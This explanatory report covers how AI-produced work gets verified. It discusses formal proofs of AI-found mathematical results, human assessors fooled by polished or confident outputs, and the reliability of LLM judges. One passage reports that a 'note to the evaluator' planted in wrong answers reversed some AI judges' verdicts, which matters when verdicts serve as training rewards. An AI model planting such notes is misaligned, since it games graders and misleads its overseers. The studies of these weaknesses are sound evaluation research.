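The Jacobian conjecture shows how little checking a famous result can need. It concerns maps that use polynomials to turn a point (x, y, z) into three new numbers. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space around each point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the map has an inverse near that point. According to *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026), the conjecture was that if the determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, the whole map has a single polynomial inverse.

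In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample found with the AI model Claude Fable. In one form, the map is:

u = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

v = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

w = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, so by the conjecture it should have an inverse. But it sends three different points to the same place:

| x | y | z | u | v | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
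| 0 | 0 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −3/2 | 13/2 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3/2 | 13/2 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |

No inverse can send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to all three. A reader can check the table by hand in a few minutes, and Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* provides short code that verifies the counterexample. Tao found the counterexample extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. Checks in Lean appeared on the day of the announcement, and *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) added an independent check in Isabelle. Because the calculation is so short, these formal checks mainly rule out algebra mistakes.

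The local smoothing conjecture has no such shortcut. The conjecture, which dates from 1991, limits how strongly waves can concentrate. It implies the Kakeya conjecture, about how small a space can be if a needle can point in every direction inside it. An OpenAI model found a proof on 18 October 2026, and a Lean version followed a day later. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), which announced the result on 26 October, calls its manuscripts "a form of raw research data". The company asked outside experts to organise groups to work out what the new results mean. Most of the human reading was still to come when the Lean certificate was finished. Checking the formal statement also takes more background than checking the table above, since it concerns averages of waves over space and time.

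The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, for which a 2019 proof was retracted, now has a proof that has a certificate and that people have read. The conjecture concerns polynomials whose variables are each 0 or 1 and whose values stay between 0 and 1. If a polynomial's value varies enough, at least one variable must have a substantial influence on it, however many variables there are. Aaronson and Ambainis had shown that this would rule out exponential quantum speedups for yes-or-no questions about most random inputs, when speed is measured by how many times the computer reads its input.

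*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (PSI, 2026) describes how Physical Superintelligence (PSI) ran a research system on a non-public Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean accepted it. Four researchers who had proved a special case in August then read the full proof and wrote an exposition. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*, Aaronson (2026) said he believed the proof because of the Lean certificate and the experts' understanding, though he did not yet understand it himself.

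The definition of "influence" shows what a careful reader has to look for in a formal statement. PSI explains it in words as the average change in the polynomial's value when the bit flips, and in an illustration as the average of the squared change. Take the polynomial from that illustration:

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2 if x₂ is 1 and has no effect if x₂ is 0. The influence of x₁ is therefore 0.1 by the first definition and 0.02 by the second. The choice of definition doesn't matter for this conjecture, because a change between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square, and the average of the squares is never smaller than the square of the average. A lower bound under one definition therefore gives a lower bound under the other, with at most a different power. Another statement could be true under one definition and false under the other.

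### Proofs about software

Proof checkers can also verify programs. The specification becomes a formal statement about the program, and the proof covers every input within its terms.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* presented proofs for 123 open-source libraries, produced by Claude in a project with the company Theorem. The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* explains that the team turned the expected outcomes of these tests into formal properties of the compiled programs. Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq's kernel checked them. The proofs show that for every input under 64 MB, each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion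 (a check that programmers wrote into the code). The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all.

The guarantee has several limits:

- It covers 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test calls into a library. Other parts of the same libraries may still have bugs.
- It applies to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor. The proofs rely on a model of that processor and of Linux, with a fixed amount of memory.
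- Claude patched some of the bugs it found, and a proof about patched code does not protect anyone who runs the old version.
- Exiting normally is a much weaker property than giving the right result. An image decoder that returned a black square for every photograph could meet it.

A proof about a formal model of some code establishes nothing about the code itself if the two differ. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) raise this problem in *The proof is in the spec*, where they discuss an Anthropic engineer who had an AI model formalise a software kit in Lean. The work led to 16 sets of bug fixes, and they consider it an excellent way to find bugs. But they argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the formal model. Their employer sells verification services, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but other projects support it. Cryspen's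 *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reports that over a decade of projects, bugs kept appearing in the unverified code around verified components, while large verified components stayed free of them. Anthropic and Theorem narrowed the gap by proving properties of the compiled program instead of a hand-made description of it, though their models of the processor and of Linux could still be wrong.

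### Is a solution a proxy for understanding?

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI models could now solve important open problems. But they objected that solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for the main goal of conceptual understanding, according to *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026) in the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 (Yicai). Famous problems are useful landmarks because, in the past, whoever solved one had usually found a new idea. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified that idea, sometimes for decades, until students could learn it from a textbook. If AI companies measure progress by the number of problems solved, they can increase that number without producing the understanding that used to come with it. The medallists also complained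 that hurried announcements left too little time to write results up properly and credit earlier work.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding. In a reply in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he argues that ideas of what counts as understanding, and even as a valid proof, have changed before. Mathematicians came to accept computer-assisted proofs, and the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. He sees an AI system's proof that takes many people to interpret as a continuation of the same history.

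Nguyen works for a company that the declaration criticises, but his argument has some support from mathematicians whose own problems AI has solved. Yuen had left one such problem open in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he presumed that OpenAI's proof was correct because there was said to be a Lean version. He was pleased that the proof started from his own paper and went beyond it with techniques that specialists in other fields probably knew. But he found OpenAI's account of the model's reasoning opaque and expected to need some time to digest the proof.

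The medallists' argument about time is harder to answer. A readable exposition of the Aaronson-Ambainis proof appeared within days of its announcement because four specialists had already spent months on a special case. OpenAI's October release contained 372 results, and few of them are likely to have had such well-prepared readers.

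## How well do human assessors tell correct outputs from plausible ones?

No test suite or proof checker can decide whether a hospital discharge letter, a legal memo or a summary of new research is correct, so a person has to read and judge it. People have knowledge that automatic checks lack, but they also respond to length, tone and layout, and a model can get all of those right while getting the facts wrong.

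### Verdicts, comparisons and rubrics

The simplest task for an assessor is to accept or reject a single output. The assessor has to decide how good is good enough, and two careful people may set different thresholds.

Asking assessors to compare two outputs avoids the problem, and picking the better one is often easier than judging either alone. But when both are wrong, assessors can still pick one, and may do so because of its layout. Some studies therefore let them answer "both" or "neither".

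A rubric score depends only on what the criteria cover. Suppose a user reports sudden chest pain. The rubric awards 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 5 for asking when the pain began, and deducts 8 for advising the user to wait until morning. A reply that tells the user to call an ambulance and asks when the pain began scores 15 out of 15. If it also wrongly states that aspirin makes blood clot faster, it still scores 15, because no criterion covers that error.

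The same outputs can look better or worse depending on what reviewers are asked. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, an evaluation at a Dutch academic hospital, reviewers examined AI-written and physician-written letters for 292 cases. For correctness, the AI letter scored at least as well as the physician's in 98.3% of comparisons. But when asked whether they trusted each letter, at least one of the two reviewers said no for 43 of the AI letters (14.7%) and only 13 of the physicians' (4.5%). The AI letters were also somewhat less complete, which may explain part of the difference in trust.

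### HealthBench and GDPval

OpenAI published two benchmarks in 2025 that use experts differently. In HealthBench, physicians write the standard that an AI model applies, while in GDPval, professionals judge the outputs themselves.

HealthBench consists of 5,000 conversations about health. A group of 262 physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with almost 49,000 different criteria in total. To check the grading, OpenAI had physicians judge whether replies met 34 criteria that recur across many conversations, and compared their verdicts with those of its grader, GPT-4.1. The grader reached an F1 score of 0.71, averaged over "met" and "not met". In five of the seven conversation themes, it matched the physicians' verdicts better than the average physician did. Physicians must therefore have disagreed fairly often, even when judging replies against a written criterion.

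GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks and produced their own solutions. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the AI's work with the human's, without knowing which was which, and rated the AI's work as better, equally good or worse. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, pairs of experts agreed 71% of the time.

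A model's win in GDPval means that an expert preferred its document to a human's, which may also contain mistakes. The first results, for models that are now old, show that the model experts prefer may not be the most accurate. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best overall results and was strongest on presentation, such as formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy.

### Cohen's kappa

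Agreement of 71% or 85% is hard to interpret on its own, because two assessors who accept almost everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads closely. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In the following example, assessors A and B judge the same 100 outputs.

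| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| A rejects | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

The two assessors agree on 85 of the 100 outputs. One accepts 88% of them and the other 87%, so if their verdicts were unrelated, both would accept 0.88 × 0.87, or 76.56%, and both would reject 0.12 × 0.13, or 1.56%. Chance agreement is therefore 78.12%, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812), or about 0.31. If each assessor had accepted half of the outputs, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70.

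The results for the discharge letters are similar. The reviewers agreed on 258 of the 292 AI letters, or 88%. If they are treated as a fixed pair, kappa is between 0.28 and 0.31, depending on which reviewer rejected each of the 34 letters they disagreed on. They agreed on 95.5% of the physicians' letters, yet kappa is zero or slightly negative because they never both rejected the same letter.

The reviewers may still have been careful. When nearly every letter is good, they have few chances to show that they can recognise a bad one, and a handful of verdicts can change kappa a lot. Readers need the four counts as well as kappa to know which situation applies.

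### Why agreement is not accuracy

When two assessors disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. A pair who disagree on 15 of 100 outputs have therefore made at least 15 mistakes between them, an average of 7.5 each. They may have made more, because they can both be wrong about an output they agree on.

Suppose 30 of 100 outputs are incorrect, and 20 of those come with an impressive list of references. Two assessors both accept these 20, reject the other 10 and accept every correct output. They agree on all 100 and kappa is 1, but each has a false positive rate of 67%. High agreement is good evidence of accuracy only if the assessors tend to make different mistakes, and people who like the same style of writing may well make the same ones.

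### Experiments that varied the tone

The clearest evidence that style affects assessors' judgments comes from experiments that varied the style of an output. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models respond more or less assertively. Compared with expert annotators, paid online workers missed more factual errors when the wording was assertive. This finding is about readers, who have probably changed less since then than models have.

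In a study published in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*, Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested how a conversational style affects the credibility of false health answers. They told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant submitted one question from a prepared set and received a false answer in either a more or a less conversational style. One false answer claimed that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that participants found the more conversational version more credible. McVerry's account for Penn State University does not give the size of the effect.

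Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, similarly found that warmth made people more likely to agree with a chatbot's incorrect answers. But Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, found that politeness had the opposite effect in an experiment using a difficult quiz. Warmth, chattiness and politeness are different things, and these findings don't show that every pleasant manner makes people less careful.

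A misleading output can also seem more useful than an accurate one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory. Participants rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative, and afterwards reported more trust in AI.

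These participants were taking part in a conversation rather than grading it, and agreement with a theory may feel more cooperative than criticism of it. The model that argued against the theory did better on some other measures. It produced more of the large changes in belief and greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while the model that argued for the theory had little effect on the posts. Even so, anyone using ratings of informativeness as a stand-in for correctness would have preferred the wrong model.

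### Emergency doctors and false abstracts

A trial in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* tested doctors in their own field. The researchers recruited 20 physicians in emergency medicine and trauma surgery at four German hospitals, and each judged four research abstracts written by GPT-5. Half of the abstracts were accurate. The other half made deliberately false claims and gave plausible explanations for them. Yesil (2026), in *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts*, gives these counts:

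| | Would act on it | Would not act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate abstract | 31 | 9 |
| False abstract | 23 | 17 |

The doctors would have acted on 57.5% of the false abstracts and rejected 22.5% of the accurate ones. Of the 54 abstracts they would have acted on, 57% were accurate, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. The likelihood ratio, which is the acceptance rate for accurate abstracts divided by the rate for false ones, was 1.35 (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.85). The interval just includes 1, the ratio expected if the doctors could not tell the two kinds apart. The trial was also small, and it measured what doctors said they would do, not how they treat patients.

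Yesil, a physician, blames the polished prose. The trial cannot establish that, because the doctors gave the true and false abstracts nearly the same average scores for structure (3.23 and 3.20) and grammar (3.40 and 3.43). Testing the effect of polish would have required some badly written abstracts.

The doctors gave higher scores for structure, precision and perceived accuracy to the abstracts they would act on. But the same doctors gave the scores and made the decisions, so a good overall impression could have both raised the scores and made them more willing to act. The numbers also fit a simpler explanation, which is that a reader who sees only the abstract may be unable to tell that a claim is false if it comes with a plausible mechanism and the abstract is as well written as a true one.

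### Students and circuit diagrams

Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction*, asked 24 undergraduates who were taking or had recently taken a digital logic course to judge AI answers to ten questions about circuits. These questions have exact answers, such as the sequence of states a counter passes through. For each question, a student compared the answers of two models and decided whether one, both or neither was correct.

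On the first seven questions, none of the three models' answers matched the official solution, but 68% of the students' judgements accepted at least one wrong answer. Each judgement covered two answers, and a student might have accepted only one of them, so the false positive rate per answer was between 34% and 68%. The wrong answers were confidently worded and well organised, and they often described a standard textbook circuit instead of the one in the diagram. A student who remembers the textbook better than the diagram could easily find such an answer convincing.

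The students most often named GPT-5.2 Pro as correct, although Gemini 3 Pro did better against the official solutions. Perplexity, another AI system, did that grading and gave no partial credit. The students knew which model had written each answer and chose which ones to compare, so reputation could have influenced them. None of the answers to those seven questions was correct, so the 68% does not show whether the students accepted correct answers more readily than incorrect ones.

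### How impressions replace criteria

Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, examined how assessors reach their verdicts. Three evaluators judged answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat in three rounds, without knowing which chatbot had written them. In the first two rounds they scored each answer from 1 to 5 on qualities such as correctness, depth and relevance. In the third they reported errors with a yes or no and a description. Two analysts judged the same answers and then studied the evaluators' comments.

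The evaluators often confused the criteria. Some of their comments on correctness were about depth or consistency, and comments on relevance were about whether they agreed. One prompt was a request for help planning a train journey, and one answer lacked an actual timetable. One evaluator gave that answer the lowest score for relevance, another gave it a middle score and the third gave it the highest.

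Length and references raised the scores, even when the references were poor. Asked about bus passengers' rights after a delay, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and Le Chat 386, but the analysts found no matching gain in quality. The evaluators also wanted more than the question asked for. One prompt asked for a public health problem that marred the 2024 Olympics, and an evaluator criticised the answer for naming only one. That was not a fault under the specification, so preferring long answers can cause false negatives as well as false positives.

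In the last round, the prompts referred to things that do not exist. One asked what had changed in a supposed UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, then listed changes anyway. None of the three evaluators reported the problem, although they knew the purpose of the experiment.

All of the evaluators and analysts belonged to the research team, the models are from 2025, and the study reports no overall error rate. Longer answers also differed from shorter ones in content, so the study does not isolate the effect of length. It is more useful for explaining how readers reach wrong verdicts than for estimating how often they do.

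### What expertise adds

Experts can notice errors that general readers cannot. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, describe a question about how engineers tested a large array of microphones before using it. A model developer who read the AI's answer noted only that it lacked detail and left out crucial information. An expert on the array also saw that the answer omitted the first test and so got the order of the tests wrong. The engineers had identified most of their later improvements through that first test.

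A survey by van der Lee and colleagues, which Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite, found that only 28% of the studies it covered used domain experts to evaluate automatically generated text.

But expertise in a field is not always enough. The German doctors were judging abstracts in acute care, and the specialists whom Huang and colleagues recruited for *DeepFact* judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. The expert on the microphone array had an advantage over both groups, because Martin-Boyle and colleagues had scientists judge answers about papers they had written themselves, so they already knew what the sources contained. A cardiologist reading an unfamiliar claim about the heart has to work out whether it is true or look it up, and may do neither if the claim sounds right.

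Experts also differ in what work they accept. The software maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had merged. A single expert's rejection is therefore weak evidence that an output is incorrect, unless the expert can point to the error.

### Naming the errors to look for

Martin-Boyle and colleagues also tested whether a list of common errors helps assessors. With three experts, they analysed 68 answers and sorted the mistakes into 20 patterns, including invented technical terms and fabricated citations. Ten other scientists then judged answers about their own papers. Without the list, they tended to notice incorrect or incomplete answers. The list appeared to help them find errors they had overlooked, particularly subtle hallucinations and faulty citations.

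Oliveira and colleagues had much less success with separate criteria. One likely reason is that their criteria named broad qualities. An assessor can answer "Is the answer relevant?" from a general impression, but has to check something specific to answer "Does this citation exist?" The scientists also knew the source papers, an advantage Oliveira's evaluators didn't have.

Neither study proves that criteria improve accuracy. The study of ten scientists had no comparison group that reread the answers without the list, and rereading alone might have uncovered some of the same errors. HealthBench's criteria are mostly specific, but its physicians still disagreed about them, so a precise list reduces the room for interpretation but doesn't eliminate it.

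### More time, more assessors and hidden names

These studies offer only indirect evidence on whether giving assessors more time to check reduces their mistakes. GDPval's experts spent over an hour on a comparison and still disagreed 29% of the time. Oliveira and colleagues cut the number of prompts from ten to seven and then to six, and simplified the form for the last round, but misreadings and disagreements continued. They also changed the type of question, so this doesn't clearly show that the lighter workload made no difference. Time probably helps most when assessors spend it checking facts instead of rereading.

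Adding assessors can increase the share of incorrect outputs that are accepted. Suppose three doctors judge each abstract independently, with the same error rates as in the German trial, and the majority decides. They would accept 87% of the accurate abstracts, up from 77.5%, but also 61% of the false ones, up from 57.5%. A majority vote lowers the false positive rate only if each assessor accepts fewer than half of the incorrect outputs. If all three doctors had to agree, they would accept 19% of the false abstracts and 47% of the accurate ones. If the doctors tend to make the same mistakes, a majority vote changes the error rates even less.

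Hiding who or what wrote an output prevents assessors from rewarding a familiar name, as the students who compared named models may have done. Assessors can still be influenced by style. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* did not know which chatbot they were reading and still favoured long answers. None of these studies compared blind and open assessment of the same outputs, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

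### Do assessors use the sources they have?

The remedy with the best evidence is giving people a way to check the answer. Liao and Sundar divided their participants among four versions of the health assistant. One had no verification, one had a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, one had a button that users could click to check the answer against evidence, and one made them click it before continuing. The icon did not reduce trust in the false answers. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and nearly half of the users who had the optional button clicked it.

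The people who chose to click may have been more sceptical to begin with, which is why the version with a compulsory check matters. The experiment also used only false answers, so a button that made people distrust everything would have looked just as successful. Only a test that includes correct answers can show whether verification improves judgement or merely makes people stricter.

Yazan and colleagues also found that people kept relying on a chatbot when they had fact-checking tools. Whether they verified answers depended mainly on the user, since some people always checked and others never did. Those who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, but this may be because more careful people consult more sources. Models can also repeat the same error, as all five did with the EU regulation on plastics.

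A tool's effect therefore depends on how many people use it as well as on how good it is. Suppose readers accept 60% of incorrect answers when they don't use a checking tool and 10% when they do. If half of them use it, they accept 35% overall. Improving the tool until it catches every error would lower that to 30%, while getting everyone to use the existing tool would lower it to 10%.

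## Can another AI model judge correctness?

People grade slowly, and many skip the checks that would improve their verdicts. A model judge is faster and cheaper, but it may lack the knowledge to grade an answer, or it may make the same mistake as the model that wrote it.

### The prompt and the verdict

Most model judges are ordinary language models with a special prompt. The prompt contains the user's question, one or more outputs and some instructions, for example to mark an answer as correct or incorrect and to ignore its length. The model often writes a short analysis before its verdict, and a program then extracts the verdict from the text. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, made the first systematic study of this method and described three forms of it:

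- In single grading, the judge gives one answer a score or a verdict.
- In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers or declares a tie.
- In reference-guided grading, the prompt also contains a reference answer.

A rubric can take the place of the reference, as it does in HealthBench.

When an AI model judges which of two answers is better, its verdict can depend on which answer comes first. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write two similar answers to each question and showed them to AI judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65% of the pairs. Claude-v1 did so for only 24% and usually chose whichever answer came first. The common remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the verdicts match.

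Some of these early judges also favored padded answers. The researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and inserted a reworded copy of the list before the original, which added length but no information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in 9%.

### Agreement with people is not error detection

Zheng and colleagues' main evidence for model judges was agreement with human preferences. They recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare answers to MT-bench, their set of 80 two-part questions. When both sides expressed a clear preference, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time.

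These figures show that GPT-4 could stand in for a human rater, but not that either of them noticed errors. Suppose 100 pairs each contain one correct and one incorrect answer, and people prefer the correct one in 70. A judge that agrees with people on 85 pairs could be right on as many as 85, if people were wrong in all 15 disagreements, or as few as 55, if they were right in all 15. A judge trained on human ratings won't necessarily do better, because it inherits the raters' biases, as *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out.

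Zheng and colleagues also found that GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 comparisons of answers to maths questions. It made this mistake even on a problem it could solve when asked separately, so the wrong answer in the prompt had misled it. Telling GPT-4 to solve the problem before grading reduced the failures to 6, but it often copied the error into its own working. Having it solve the problem in a separate conversation, then supplying that solution as a reference, reduced the failures to 3.

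*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests error detection with 350 pairs of answers, each containing one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question. The questions cover general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and a program can check the answers to all of them. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, so a judge can't rely much on differences in style. When GPT-4o judged the pairs, it did only slightly better than guessing. Tan and colleagues expected this because they had chosen questions that GPT-4o answered correctly only some of the time. They reasoned that a model that can't answer a question reliably will also struggle to recognise the right answer.

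### Can a judge grade a question it cannot answer?

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested that reasoning. The researchers took 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-bench and worked with experts to write 160 new ones on business and finance. Six models answered all 200 questions. Three analysts with finance degrees marked each of the 1,200 answers, counting it as incorrect if any part was wrong. The researchers dropped the 13% of answers on which the analysts reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then judged both single answers and pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer.

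Each judge worked with no reference answer, with one it had written itself, or with one that a person had written or corrected. The corrections mattered because 15 of the 40 original MT-bench references, which GPT-4 had written, were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as 0, when it is 3.

The table shows how closely judges agreed with analysts, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. It separates the questions the judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

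| Judge and task | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, single answers | Correct | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o, single answers | Incorrect | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o, pairs | Correct | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o, pairs | Incorrect | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, single answers | Correct | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, single answers | Incorrect | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |

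Without a reference, each judge agreed with the analysts much less on questions it had answered incorrectly itself. The gap nearly vanished once the judge had a human-written reference, so the main cause was that the judge lacked the right answer, not that answers to hard questions are harder for anyone to grade. An overall score can hide this weakness if the judge can answer most of the questions. Without a reference, GPT-4o's overall kappa on single answers was 0.48, but it was only 0.21 on the questions GPT-4o had got wrong.

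Giving a judge model its own answer as a reference helps little when that answer is wrong. When GPT-4o compared pairs of responses, using its own reference raised its kappa, a measure of agreement, from 0.51 to 0.78 on questions it could answer correctly. On questions it couldn't, kappa fell from 0.28 to 0.14, although that drop is within the margin of error.

Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a small judge with good references can beat a large one without them. On single answers, Qwen 2.5 7B with human references scored 0.63, while GPT-4o with its own references scored 0.52. On pairs, however, GPT-4o scored higher, 0.64 to 0.56.

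Human-written references help because they are correct. When the researchers used only GPT-4o references that people had checked and found correct, the judges did about as well as with human-written ones (kappa of 0.61 and 0.69, not a significant difference). Deliberately wrong references reduced kappa to 0.21, well below the 0.46 for no reference, because the judges then rejected many correct answers. A person who knows the answer can therefore check a model's reference instead of writing one.

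The study probably overstates somewhat how accurate the judges with human references are. The analysts saw the same references, so a mistake in one could lead both judge and analyst to the same wrong verdict, which would count as agreement.

### How well judges do in late 2026

The judges in those studies are now old, and newer ones do much better on the same kind of test. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, ran several current models on JudgeBench without references:

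| Judge | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.1% |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 93.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 94.7% |

Reasoning here means working through the problem at length before giving a verdict. It raised the score of Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, from 65.6% to 84.0%.

A reference answer can replace much of that reasoning. Subramanian also tested 14 decision models, which return a probability for each possible verdict without writing any text. The best scored 84.6% without a reference. With a short reference by GPT-5.6, 11 of the 14 scored between 90% and 93%. In another test, the judges had to pick a correct answer from 16 attempts at a question. GPT-5.6 with reasoning succeeded on 91% of questions, at 8.3 cents per question. The decision model Jev, with one reference from GPT-5.6, also succeeded on 91%, at half a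 cent per question.

Judges that score above 90% on JudgeBench might not catch 90% of the errors in a current model's work. GPT-4o wrote all the JudgeBench answers, and the strongest judges of 2026 can probably solve most of the questions themselves. Every pair also contains one correct answer, so a judge only has to pick the better answer, and the score doesn't measure how often it would accept an incorrect answer shown alone.

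AI judges are also much more reliable when errors are obvious. To test judges for *HandsOnAid* (2026), a first-aid assistant, researchers mixed its real answers with 45 control answers, six of which contained a deliberately dangerous instruction. Four leading models from different companies caught all six and scored every control in the expected range. On the real answers, pairs of models gave the same score only 53–64% of the time, although their scores were usually within a point of each other. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that judges with a basic prompt were 97% accurate overall but 62% accurate on items classed as ambiguous, which accounted for 359 of the 406 errors. A longer prompt with more context raised accuracy on the ambiguous items only to 66%.

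A judge can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason, such as rejecting an answer for its tone when the actual error is a wrong date. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) therefore scores the reason a judge gives when it reports an error.

An output can contain text meant to sway the judge. Subramanian added a "note to the evaluator" to the incorrect answer in each pair. The note reversed 0.4% of Opus 5.5's correct verdicts, 2.3% of those from GPT-5.6 without reasoning, and 49% of those from the most vulnerable decision model. Resistance to such notes matters most when developers use a judge's verdicts as training rewards.

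### A model checking its own work

Many agents check their own output before returning it. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) measured how often a model's checks agree with what it generated. They had each of ten models produce something with a stated property, then asked the same model whether the output had that property. In one case, Gemini 2.5 gave the six-yard line on a football pitch as an example and listed its attributes, such as being clearly marked. When asked to evaluate this output, it answered that the line did not have all of them. Across 491 concepts, such as Bayes' rule and drug interactions, agreement varied widely between models, even those with similar benchmark scores.

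Even high agreement between a writer and a checker doesn't show that an answer is correct, although disagreement shows that at least one of them is wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that more self-consistent models were also more likely to repeat physician-confirmed medical mistakes, even after accounting for their scores on medical exam questions. A model that applies the same wrong rule when writing and checking will approve its own mistake.

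The medical result comes from comparing models with each other. Within a single model, the concepts it applied most consistently were not noticeably more prone to mistakes. With so few models, some other difference between them might explain the pattern, and a model that tends to answer yes will also look consistent. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a model's approval of its own work as evidence that the work is correct.

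### Self-preference and shared errors

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs too highly. Zheng and colleagues saw hints of it in 2023 but had too little data to confirm it. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges had a higher false positive rate on their own answers than on other models' answers. A human-written reference reduced this difference, which was especially large when the judge had no reference or had written its own.

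Using a different model as the judge prevents a model from favoring its own answers, but the two models may still share a mistake because they learned from similar data. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens, using two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one with 71 models and the other with 349. In the smaller collection, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In the larger one, whose questions mostly have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

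Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A weaker model correctly answers 60 of those 80 and none of the other 20, while a stronger model correctly answers all 80 and 10 of the other 20. When the judge and the graded model are both wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
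|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 90 |
| Accepted, judge also correct | 60 | 80 |
| Accepted, same wrong answer | 12 | 6 |
| Approval rate | 72% | 86% |

The judge approves 12 of the weaker model's mistakes and rejects 10 of the stronger model's correct answers, so a real lead of 30 percentage points shrinks to 14. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in their data, where judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

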